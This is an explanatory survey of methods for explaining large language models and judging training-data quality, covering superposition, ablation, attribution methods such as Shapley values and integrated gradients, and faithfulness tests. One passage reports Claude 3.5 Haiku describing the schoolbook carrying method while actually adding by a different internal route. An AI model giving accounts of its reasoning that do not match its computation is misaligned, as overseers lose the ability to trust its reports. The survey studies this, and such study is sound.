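# Explaining large foundation models and assessing the quality of their training data: methods and gaps

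## What it means to explain a foundation model and to assess its data

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The best-known examples are the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, though developers also build foundation models for images, speech and medical scans. Baxter and Germani (2026), in *Foundational values for foundation models*, emphasize reuse. For them, a network trained to predict the next word becomes a foundation model only when people use it for other tasks, such as recalling facts or reasoning logically.

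Hospitals, banks and public offices build systems on foundation models, and the people who must vouch for those systems will want to know why a model produces a given output and whether its training data was good. Researchers have developed many methods for answering both questions, but they use "explain" and "quality" in several senses, and a method that works for one sense can be useless for another. A rough picture of how a language model is made helps to separate these senses.

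### How a language model is made

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. For example, a good model assigns most of the probability to "Austin" after "The capital of Texas is". To produce an answer, the software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

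The model is a long chain of arithmetic arranged in layers. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, often many billions of them, and they hold whatever the model has learned. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes at each layer, which change with every input while the parameters stay the same. A few worked examples in a prompt can therefore improve an answer without any training, because they alter only the activations.

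Training sets the parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the training program works through a corpus (a huge collection of documents, mostly from the web) and compares the model's prediction at each position with the token that actually follows. If the model gave that token probability *p*, the loss at that position is −log *p*. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, and certainty costs nothing. The program averages the loss over a batch of text and computes the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Then it moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

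θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the average loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the size of the step. The corpora can grow so large because the right answers are already in the text and nobody has to label it. Even a small academic run takes a lot of data and computation. For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained several versions of Olmo-1B, a small open language model, on 20 to 26 billion tokens each. Each run used 16 specialised processors for up to 12 hours.

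Developers choose the data, the architecture and the objective, and repeated gradient steps set the model's parameters. During this procedure, no one writes down a rule that a person could later look up.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and post-training turns it into one that answers questions and follows instructions. In post-training, developers train the model on prompts paired with good responses (instruction tuning), on people's preferences between rival answers, and on tasks such as mathematics problems, where a program can check the result and reward success. Improvements in capability increasingly come from this stage, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on that year's International AI Safety Report. A current model's training data therefore includes much more than its web corpus, and an assessor who looks only at the corpus will miss material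 that shaped how the model behaves.

### Four things that "explain this output" can mean

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the model answers "Austin". A request to explain that answer could mean any of four things.

Explaining a foundation model could mean identifying which parts of the input mattered. This kind of explanation scores each token by its influence on the output. For example, replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the question should change the answer, while replacing "contains" with "includes" should not. The scores don't show how the model got from the question to the answer.

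It could also mean asking which internal computation produced the answer. The model might have memorised the answer, or it might have worked out the state first and then the capital. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, investigated this in one of its own models. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that researchers found activity representing Dallas being in Texas, which then connected to a separate representation of Austin as the Texan capital. When they replaced the "Texas" activity with "California" activity, the output changed to "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than finding the activity, because replacing activity that merely accompanied the answer would not have changed it.

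In a third, everyday sense, an explanation is the text a model writes when asked for its reasons. In this example, it will probably write that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. This kind of explanation is the easiest to get and to read. But it is also predicted text, and nothing in how the model generates it guarantees that it describes the computation behind the earlier answer.

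Finally, the question may be which training data caused the output. The corpus may have contained a quiz page with this exact question, or only an atlas entry and thousands of news reports from Austin. In principle, one could find out by retraining the model without the suspected documents and asking it the same question.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, put the questions about inputs, internal parts and training data into one formal scheme, in which an attribution method scores each input feature, model component or training example for a given output. They argue that the three families of method share their techniques and differ mainly in what they score. Methods in all three change something and measure the effect on the output, compute gradients, or fit a simple linear model to the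 behaviour. This is a fair description of the mathematics, but it largely leaves out how much computation each family needs, which varies greatly. Removing a word takes one more run of the model, while removing a training document takes, strictly speaking, a new training run. The scheme also doesn't cover the model's stated reasons, because they are prose rather than scores.

Which meaning of "explain" matters depends on who is asking. A bank customer who wants to know why a model rejected her loan application probably cares which entries on the application affected the decision. An engineer trying to stop a model from repeating a false claim might benefit more from knowing which training documents led the model to make it.

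### Faithfulness and plausibility

Any explanation can be judged on its plausibility, meaning how convincing it is to people, and on its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects the process that actually led to the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) set out these terms in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and much of the field still uses them.

A model can give a convincing explanation of its answer that does not describe how it reached that answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, works internally. To add 36 and 59, the model used two parallel paths, one to estimate the total and the other to find its exact last digit, then combined the results to get 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, however, it described the schoolbook method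 of adding the columns and carrying the 1. That method is correct, but it is not the one the model used. Anthropic suggests this happens because the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums without such a guide.

Anthropic acknowledges that the account of the two paths is itself only partly faithful. Its tracing method captures a fraction of the total computation even on short prompts, and some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools.

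Jacovi and Goldberg give an example of why the distinction matters outside the laboratory. A judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation, and reading it more carefully would not reveal the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot rate faithfulness by inspection, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. People's ratings measure plausibility, which, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it, does not depend on whether the model's prediction was correct.

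A test of faithfulness therefore has to involve the model itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which adopts Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions, requires an explanation to yield predictions about what the model would do under changed conditions, which an experiment could refute. Exchanging Texas for California is such a test. An explanation that passes one test will still differ from the model's computation on some inputs, because explanations are approximations and lose information. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and set of inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

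### Two meanings of data quality

The terms for describing data are even less settled. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) reports that data quality has no consensus definition. It uses "quality" to mean freedom from noise, errors and formatting faults, and "value" to mean what an example contributes to the model's performance, a distinction that other authors often don't make.

A text can be high-quality in its properties but of little use for training. A carefully edited encyclopedia article on photosynthesis, for example, is accurate, clear and well organised. If the corpus already contains fifty copies of it, a fifty-first has the same properties but teaches the model almost nothing new.

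Serious research supports both answers. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) takes the properties view in a very pure form. In its simplest model, each data item is a true value plus a noise term, ξᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ, and quality is highest when every εᵢ is zero. Under this definition, even the fifty-first copy of a noise-free item would have maximum quality.

Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, take the other view and define quality by what training on the data achieves. They scored instruction-tuning examples on four simple measures. For each measure, they sorted the examples, split them into thirds with equal numbers of tokens, and trained a separate model on each third. The most reliable predictor of useful data was the length of the response relative to the prompt. This makes sense, because a single-letter answer to a long multiple-choice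 question can be correct and still give the model very little to learn from. The evidence is somewhat thin, though. Necula and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and the models differed clearly in how well they predicted unseen text, but the scores for the answers they wrote overlapped heavily.

Objectionable text can also be useful training data. Li and colleagues kept a fixed amount of filtered web text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, in amounts up to a quarter of the training data. A moderate amount raised scores on a test of general knowledge. As the share of 4chan posts grew, the models got steadily better at recognising toxic language but also produced more of it. When the researchers adjusted the models' activations during use to suppress toxicity, however, models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than models trained on none. Because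 the amount of filtered text was fixed, adding 4chan posts also increased the total amount of text, which may account for part of the gain in knowledge. The experiment also covers only a small model, and Li and colleagues advise against going as high as a quarter.

Still, it shows why the two meanings call for different methods. An assessor can check many properties of a document by reading it, but not its usefulness, which depends on the rest of the corpus, on post-training and on what the developer wants the model to do.

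### How assessors test a conventional application, and why foundation models break the procedure

Before foundation models arrived, assessors of machine-learning systems had a workable procedure. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024), a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, describes that procedure. The paper is an early statement of the problem, and its figures for model size are out of date, but its central argument does not depend on them.

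Their running example is a camera system that recognises pedestrians for a self-driving car. The developers first have to specify what the system should do, such as whether it must recognise a person at the edge of the picture when only a hand is visible, or somebody in full view but more than a hundred metres away. They also have to specify the conditions under which it must work, which the car industry calls the operational design domain. A picture taken in complete darkness would fall outside it. The purpose determines how strict the requirements are, since the same detector could be used to switch on a porch light, where a mistake would do little harm.

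Once the domain is fixed, the assessor can check whether the test data covers it. The images should show pedestrians of different sizes, in different clothes and positions, at different times of day. The system might get an almost perfect but worthless score on a test set without any pedestrians. An assessor with access to the training data can check it the same way and find gaps before the car encounters the missing situations on the road.

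Foundation models make even the first step of this difficult. Mock and colleagues consider it practically impossible to describe the range of possible inputs systematically, because the model handles an open number of tasks in an unlimited number of fields. Without that description, developers cannot judge whether the test data cover the range, and any collection of evidence about the model as a whole stays incomplete. They use benchmarks instead, which are fixed sets of test tasks for comparing models. A benchmark can show that one model summarises news articles better than another, but it gives much weaker grounds for trusting either of them with a legal contract.

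Purpose is also missing. Making a model fairer may make it less accurate, and whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the application.

A second obstacle is that outsiders usually cannot see the training data. Assessors must therefore rely more on the test data, the part of the procedure that the open input range has already weakened. Developers can choose to open their data, and some do. Olmo-1B, the model in the 4chan experiment, is open from its data cleaning through to its evaluation. But every foundation model has an open input range, so even if all developers published their corpora, assessors would still have no defined domain to compare them with.

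Mock and colleagues conclude that assessors should examine specific applications and give up on certifying the model in general. This is sound advice for narrow tools. They show that one can define a domain even for a language model. In their example, the model reads about a coin and works out which side is up, and the domain is limited to texts with at most two flips. But a public chatbot is an application too, and its range of inputs is hardly narrower than that of the underlying model. Tests of a chatbot can only sample from this range, which nobody has managed to delimit. Confidence about untested inputs has to rest on something more, such as knowledge of how the model arrives at its outputs or what it learned from.

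## Why large models are hard to explain

Size is the obvious obstacle to understanding how a model arrives at its outputs. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model such as Llama or Qwen, and the parameters and source code together describe its behaviour completely. But even a small model, with 7 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each, contains 56 billion bits. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, estimate that a person reading English day and night takes in about 4 billion bits a year, so reading this model once would take about 14 years.

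Size is only part of the problem. Researchers have found some of the same difficulties in networks with a handful of neurons, where they can inspect every number.

### More features than dimensions

A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its activation is one number. A neuron that responded only to mentions of Texas would be easy to interpret, but such neurons seem to be rare in language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, such as legal text, Hebrew script and DNA sequences.

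The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, and the model usually represents it as a direction in its activations. A layer with two neurons has two dimensions, because its activations form a point in a plane. It can represent two features without interference if their directions are at right angles, but a third feature's direction has to overlap with at least one of them.

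Suppose the layer represents three features by the arrows (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), each of length 1 and at 120 degrees to the others. The layer adds up the arrows of the active features, and the next step reads a feature by taking the dot product of this sum with that feature's arrow. The dot product of any two different arrows is cos 120° = −0.5.

If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Networks often apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The readings then become 1, 0 and 0, which match the input. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, each reads 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the third reads −1, which becomes 0. The readings still identify the right features, but at half their strength. If all three are active at strength 1, the arrows cancel and every reading is 0, the same as if none were active.

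This arrangement works well when features are rarely active together. If each of the three is active in 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only about 0.03 percent of inputs. Giving two of the features their own dimensions and dropping the third would lose the third in 1 percent of inputs, over thirty times as often. But if each feature were active half the time, two or more would coincide in half of all inputs, and the triangle would be a poor choice.

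The example also shows where polysemantic neurons could come from. The first neuron's activation is 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the other two. The second neuron's activation is 0.87 for the second feature and −0.87 for the third. Neither neuron represents a single feature, even though the three feature directions are evenly spaced.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce such arrangements. They made up lists of artificial features and trained tiny networks to squeeze each list into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it:

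x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of feature strengths, W is the matrix that compresses it (its columns are the features' directions), Wᵀ is the transpose of W, used to recover the features, and b is an adjustable offset. In one experiment, the networks had 20 features and 5 dimensions. Networks without the ReLU learned only the five most important features, and so did networks with it when all the features were always active. When the features were active less often, the networks with a ReLU represented more of them, at first as pairs pointing in opposite directions. In other runs, the features' directions formed triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra.

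Because the researchers had invented the features, they knew that the networks really used superposition and that it was not just a convenient way to describe them. They were much less sure what carries over to real models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still list superposition among the field's core hypotheses, but some researchers now argue that the things a neuron responds to are often more closely related than they look.

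A smaller model would have the same problem. In the toy networks, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features learned, so the number of features per dimension stayed the same. A small language model trained on the whole web has as much to represent as a large one, and fewer dimensions to represent it in. The small model does have fewer feature directions to find, which matters in practice because the main response to superposition is to search for those directions with sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

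### Components that stand in for one another

To learn what a component of a model does, researchers often remove it and see how the output changes. This procedure, called ablation, can mislead them if other components can do the same job.

Suppose two components each add 3 points to the score for "Austin", and the runner-up, "Houston", has 2 points. "Austin" still wins by 3 to 2 if either component is removed alone, but loses if both are removed. A researcher who tested the components one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters to the answer.

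Self-repair is harder to detect. In this case, the second component adds nothing while the first is working, but adds 3 points when the first is removed. Removing the first component therefore leaves the score unchanged, even though it contributes 3 points in normal use. In language models, the compensation tends to be partial, so ablation understates a component's role rather than hiding it completely.

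Removing components in groups would reveal the backup components. But 100 components make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples to test, and large models have many more components.

A small model helps because a researcher can test every combination of its parts, but some of those parts may still be redundant. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or (XOR), a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They searched the network's parts and found many different sub-networks that each compute XOR perfectly on their own. A neuron missing from any one of these sub-networks isn't essential, because that sub-network works without it.

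### Several explanations for one behaviour

If many sub-networks reproduce the behaviour, it is unclear which of them should count as the explanation. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data determine a single set of parameters. Méloux and colleagues applied this idea to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks. They asked whether the field's standards determine a single explanation for a given behaviour.

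Researchers take two approaches. Some first look for a circuit, a sub-network that reproduces the behaviour, and then interpret its parts. They score a circuit by how often its output differs from the full network's. Others start with a candidate algorithm and look for places in the network that could hold its intermediate results. They test a match by copying the activity there from a run on one input into a run on another and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The score is the share of swaps in which the output matches the prediction. Exchanging "Texas" for "California" in Claude was a similar swap.

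XOR suits this test because there are several ways to compute it. An algorithm can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it can check for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accept either. Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms on their network and found that both matched perfectly in several places. When they started from circuits instead of algorithms, they found many circuits that made no errors, each with several valid interpretations.

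Philosophers of science often accept more than one explanation of the same thing, such as a chemist's and a biologist's accounts of digestion. Méloux and colleagues anticipated this reply by counting two explanations as rivals only if both addressed the same behaviour and simplified the network in the same way.

A better objection is that XOR has only four possible inputs, which provide little evidence for choosing between rival explanations. A language model can be tested on endless inputs, but it also has far more parts from which to build rival explanations, and nobody can list them all. The experiments therefore show that the problem persists in small models, but not whether it gets better or worse with size.

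One response is to give up on finding a unique explanation and accept any that predicts the model's behaviour and lets people change it. This would probably satisfy an engineer fixing a fault, but it's less satisfactory for an expert witness who has to tell a court that the model rejected an applicant for one reason and not another. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) instead offers an algorithm that estimates whether two models share an interpretation, without first finding that interpretation. This helps researchers compare models, but it doesn't help them decide which of two rival explanations of the same model to believe.

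### A proof about complete explanations

Suzuki and Wang argue that better methods will not produce a short and complete account of a large model. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold: the environment is complex, the model performs well in it, the explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful.

A counting argument shows that most long lists of yes/no answers can't be shortened much. Any written explanation can be stored as a string of bits, and there are fewer than 2^(k+1) strings of at most k bits. There are 2^1000 ways to answer 1,000 unrelated yes/no questions, but fewer than 2^901 explanations of at most 900 bits. In any language fixed beforehand, such explanations can therefore describe fewer than one in 2^99 of the possible lists of answers. The exceptions are lists with a pattern. For example, if question *n* asks whether *n* is prime, a single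 sentence covers all 1,000 answers.

The theorem needs more careful definitions:

- The environment is a probability distribution over inputs x and the outputs y that belong to them. Its complexity is the average of C(y | x), the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x.
- Performance is the average of −log Q(y | x), where Q(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the output. This is the same kind of loss as in pretraining, and lower is better.
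- An explanation of the model's behaviour on x is completely faithful if a program fixed in advance can use it to compute Q(y | x) for every possible y, as precisely as anyone likes.
- Interpretability is hard to define, so Suzuki and Wang replace it with shortness. A short explanation may still be baffling, but one that is too long to read is certainly not interpretable, and for a proof of impossibility that is enough.

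The proof constructs a program that prints y and then compares its length with that of the shortest possible one. A completely faithful explanation, together with the program that interprets it, yields the model's probabilities for the input x. Those probabilities can serve as a code in which likely outputs get short codewords. A standard method, Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, gives y a codeword only slightly longer than −log Q(y | x). Anyone who has the input, the explanation and the codeword can therefore reconstruct y. Their combined length, not counting the input, can't be less than C(y | x), apart from a small cost for marking where the explanation ends and a constant for the fixed programs. Averaged over the environment, this gives

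E[−log Q(Y | X)] + E[ℓ + 2 log(ℓ + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y | X)] + c

where ℓ is the length of the explanation in bits, logarithms are to base 2 and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model. If the right-hand side is large, then either the model predicts badly or the explanation is long.

Suzuki and Wang show why measuring the complexity of the whole distribution, instead of that of single outputs, fails. If the probabilities of two very complicated outputs in a simple distribution change by a tiny amount, the new distribution takes a long program to describe exactly. But the original distribution, which has a short explanation, still predicts almost perfectly.

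The proof looks sound, but it establishes less than the paper's title suggests. For a single input, C(y | x) can't be much larger than the output itself, because a program can always print y. Suppose an answer has a complexity of 1,000 bits and the model gives it a probability of 2^−50. Ignoring the constant, the explanation must then have about 930 bits, or 133 characters of English text, which is short enough for anyone to read. If the model always gives the same answer to this input, quoting the answer counts as a completely faithful explanation, but it wouldn't satisfy anyone who asked why the model gave that answer.

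The inequality becomes a serious obstacle when one explanation has to cover many inputs. The theorem still applies if we treat a million questions as a single input and their answers as a single output. The explanation then has to grow with the number of unrelated facts the model gets right, as in the counting example.

The claim that real tasks are complex in this sense is a hypothesis, since nobody can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of everyday conversation. Suzuki and Wang argue from history that if a short program could write good text, people would not have needed huge models to do it. This argument is plausible, but it isn't part of the proof.

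Most importantly, the theorem applies to complete explanations. It doesn't prevent a bank from correctly telling a customer that her application would have succeeded with a higher income, because that statement leaves out nearly everything else about the model. It also doesn't establish how much shorter an explanation could be if small errors were allowed. Suzuki and Wang leave that question to future work, and recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application. They also want AI governance to assume that explanations will always be incomplete. That assumption is right for a general chatbot, but a complete account of the behaviour of a tool with a narrow domain, such as the coin-reading application limited to two flips, may well fit on a page.

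This is the only obstacle that a small enough model would avoid. A model's code and parameters are a completely faithful explanation of it, so a tiny model has a short, completely faithful explanation. But by the same theorem, a tiny model cannot perform well in a complex environment.

### Barriers that are argued rather than proved

A year earlier, Tan and Liu (2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers to Explaining Deep Foundation Models*, had also concluded that the difficulty comes from the models themselves rather than from immature methods. They name three barriers: scale, sensitivity to small changes, and the untraceable influence of the training data. Their paper is a short essay that argues for all three without a proof or an experiment of its own.

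Their claim about scale is the weakest, because the number of parameters alone doesn't determine whether a network can be explained. They write that scale "fundamentally prohibits" accounts that humans can understand, on the grounds that finite human concepts can't capture so many internal states. But a network with a trillion parameters that merely copies its input can be completely explained in one sentence. Suzuki and Wang use the same copying task to show why their theorem has to include the complexity of the environment.

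Tan and Liu also consider using a larger model to explain a smaller one, but object that someone would then have to explain the larger model. This objection is fair when people take the explanations on trust, but they can also test an explanation by experiment without understanding the model that produced it.

Large models can be hard to explain because they are sensitive to small changes. Models trained on the same data from different random starting points can end up with different internal representations, and models that learn a fact in one direction ("A is B") can fail to infer it in the other ("B is A"). An explanation that fits one phrasing of a question may not fit another. This is a good reason to test explanations on many variants of an input, but it doesn't show that explanation is impossible. XOR, for example, is easy to explain even though its output changes whenever either input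 flips.

Tan and Liu point out that training examples interact and that later training can overwrite the effect of earlier training. They describe calculating one example's exact contribution in large training runs as "bordering on the theoretical impossibility." This is a claim about the amount of computation needed, since retraining without the example would still measure its effect.

Tan and Liu conclude that trust should depend less on understanding how a model works and more on extensive testing. That is reasonable where no reliable explanation exists, but even a partial explanation is useful if it correctly predicts what the model will do on untested inputs.

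## Explaining an output by scoring parts of the input

Feature attribution partially explains a model's output by scoring parts of the input, without interpreting the model's internals. A "feature" here is a word, token or passage in the input, not a direction in the activations. The output to be explained must be a number, which for a language model is usually the probability of one token or that token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

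Suppose a sentiment model rates phrases from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and we can mask words so that the model doesn't see them:

| Visible words | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.3 |
| "bad" | 0.1 |
| "not bad" | 0.8 |

The two words together raise the score by 0.3. Attribution methods differ in how they divide this effect between them.

### Removing words

The simplest perturbation method, called leave-one-out or occlusion, masks one word at a time. Masking "not" lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.1, so "not" gets 0.7, and "bad" likewise gets 0.5. These add up to 1.2, four times the effect of masking both words, because each word gets full credit for the combination. The method can also give too little credit. If a document states a fact twice, removing either statement changes nothing, so both score zero. Backup components inside a model can make each other look unimportant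 in the same way.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) masks random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs, usually giving more weight to versions close to the original. The coefficients are the words' scores. If all four versions of our phrase get equal weight, LIME gives 0.25 to "not" and 0.05 to "bad". But the linear model misses each of the four outputs by 0.225, a sign that each word's effect depends on the other.

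### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Popular software called SHAP applies them to models. The method reveals the words one by one, notes how much each changes the output when it appears, and averages over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here N is the set of all n words, v(S) is the output when only the words in S are visible, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

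The two words in our phrase can be added in two orders. Adding "not" first changes the score from 0.5 to 0.3, and adding it second changes the score from 0.1 to 0.8. Its value is the average of these changes, (−0.2 + 0.7)/2 = 0.25. For "bad", the changes are −0.4 and 0.5, which average 0.05. The two values sum to 0.3, as they should, because adding both words raises the score from 0.5 to 0.8.

The Shapley values also hide the fact that each word alone lowers the score, while the two together raise it. If the effects added up, "not bad" would score 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.1. The actual score is 0.9 higher, and the Shapley calculation gives half of this difference to each word, so one word looks mildly positive and the other almost neutral. Some variants report scores for pairs of words, but a text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs.

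Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every subset of the words, which takes 2ⁿ runs for n words. This is about a million runs for 20 words and 10³⁰ for 100, so in practice software samples some of the orders. The sampled scores still sum to the right total, because the changes within each order do, but individual scores become noisy. In our example, the change from either word varies between orders with a standard deviation of 0.45. After 100 random orders, the standard error would be 0.045, nearly as large as the score for "bad". Halving the error takes four times as many orders. Scoring whole sentences instead of words takes fewer runs, but doesn't show which word in a sentence mattered.

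### Gradients and integrated gradients

Gradient methods avoid most of these runs. They use the gradient to measure how the output responds to changes in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens, whereas training uses it to measure how the loss responds to changes in the parameters. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every token at once.

However, a gradient only describes very small changes. Take the function f(x) = min(x, 1) at x = 2. Its gradient there is 0, although lowering x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′, which stands for an absent input, to the real input x:

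IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For min(x, 1) at x = 2 with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the change in output. If f is smooth enough, the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

To apply this to "not bad", we increase a for "not" and b for "bad" together from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The function f(a, b) = 0.5 − 0.2a − 0.4b + 0.9ab matches the table when a and b are each 0 or 1. Along the path a = b = α, the gradient for "not" is −0.2 + 0.9α, which averages 0.25, and the gradient for "bad" averages 0.05. These averages equal the Shapley values. The two methods usually differ on a deep network, but both divide the interaction among the individual words. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* acknowledges that it does not address interactions.

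Much of the appeal of integrated gradients is mathematical. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that others found counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness, and proves four new results, each showing that it is the only method of its class to satisfy a given set of axioms. But satisfying axioms doesn't guarantee useful scores. According to *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), Bilodeau and colleagues proved that integrated gradients and SHAP can do no better than random guessing on some practical tasks, such as finding a feature that the model wrongly relies on.

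Computing the integral can also be difficult. Software approximates it with a sum over steps along the path, and *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) repeats the original finding that 20 to 300 steps approximate the integral to within 5 percent. Nguyen got far worse results on OLMoE-1B-7B, a language model that sends each token through only a few of its many "expert" sub-networks. The median gap between the summed scores and the actual change in output was 56 percent of that change at 20 steps, 121 percent at 50 and 47 percent at 200. The choice of experts changes abruptly along the path, and gradients don't capture those changes. Keeping the choice fixed reduced the gap at 200 steps to 17 percent.

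### Testing scores by deletion

Researchers often test attributions by deleting the highest-scoring parts of the input. Two common measures are:

- comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top parts), which should be high;
- sufficiency = f(x) − f(the top parts alone), which, despite its name, should be low.

If a method ranks "not" first, its comprehensiveness is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and its sufficiency is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The word was necessary for the high score but far from enough to produce it on its own.

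The results of these tests can disagree with a check of completeness. Nguyen tested integrated gradients on OLMoE and found that, for 91 percent of the generated tokens tested, removing input tokens in the order of their scores lowered the output faster than removing them at random, even though the sums of the scores were far from the values completeness requires. So the ranking can be useful even if the sizes of the scores are wrong.

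The weakness of deletion tests is that they run the model on damaged text. Ordinary prose contains few sentences with half their words replaced by zeros or padding, so a model trained on it may respond erratically to them. If the model's output score drops, the missing words may have mattered, or the model may have reacted to the unfamiliar input. Shapley values, LIME and leave-one-out use the same kind of damaged text, so a deletion test can repeat a method's mistake and rate a wrong explanation as accurate.

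A test can also favour the method that most resembles it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared four methods for scoring passages in a prompt. One of them, ContextCite, fits a linear model to the effects of random deletions, much as LIME does. In the main comparison, ContextCite came first on all three datasets and all three models when the test measured how well scores predicted the effects of deletions.

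### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, reduce faithfulness to two conditions. Both apply to a stated set of interventions, such as masking any one token. Agreement requires the scores to predict the effect of each intervention within a tolerance ξ:

|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

where Δℓ is the observed change in the logit and Δ̂ℓ is the change the scores imply. Validity requires that training prepared the model for these interventions, so that its response to a masked token is something it learned rather than a guess about strange input.

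Madsen and colleagues argue that, by this standard, gradient methods fail agreement because sensitivity to tiny changes need not match the effect of removing a word. They argue that perturbation methods such as SHAP and occlusion fail validity because blanking out parts of the input produces inputs unfamiliar to the model. They also say that written reasoning and several methods that examine the model's internals fail agreement. "Fail" is a little strong, since they concede that any of these methods can succeed in a particular case, though none is guaranteed to.

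Agreement is also harder to achieve than the definition suggests. For "not bad", leave-one-out scores correctly predict the drop from removing either word, but they predict a drop of 1.2 from removing both, when the actual drop is 0.3. Shapley values are right for the double removal and wrong for both single removals. No pair of scores can be right for all three, because the single-removal drops of 0.7 and 0.5 don't add up to 0.3. When words interact this strongly, one score per word can be faithful only to some removals.

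### A model trained to support attribution

Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, a company that trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, to meet the conditions from the start. Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore masked tokens rather than predict the next token. The share of masked tokens varies during training from a few to almost all, so the model learns to treat a mask as missing information. Masking a word to explain an output therefore gives the model a kind of input it has trained on. To keep this true for prompts, the company masked users' prompts as well as the answers during instruction tuning.

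The developers also added a concept module just before the output layer. It rewrites the model's final activations as a sum of three parts: known concepts, such as academic publishing; unknown concepts that the model forms itself; and a remainder. Because the output layer is linear, each concept's contribution to a logit can be calculated exactly. An automated system called Atlas produced a library of more than 33,000 known concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with them. Extra loss terms train the model to detect the labelled concepts and keep the unknown ones distinct from them.

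Pretraining used 1.2 trillion tokens and ran on 320 processors for about three weeks. Training then continued on another 150 billion tokens. This amount of training is large for an interpretability experiment but small for a language model. Steerling averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks, ahead of Llama 2 7B (48.2) but behind Llama 3 8B (60.0) and OLMo 2 7B (67.3). The gap with Llama 3 widened after instruction tuning, when Steerling averaged 33.6 percent on a different set of six benchmarks and Llama 3 averaged 55.4.

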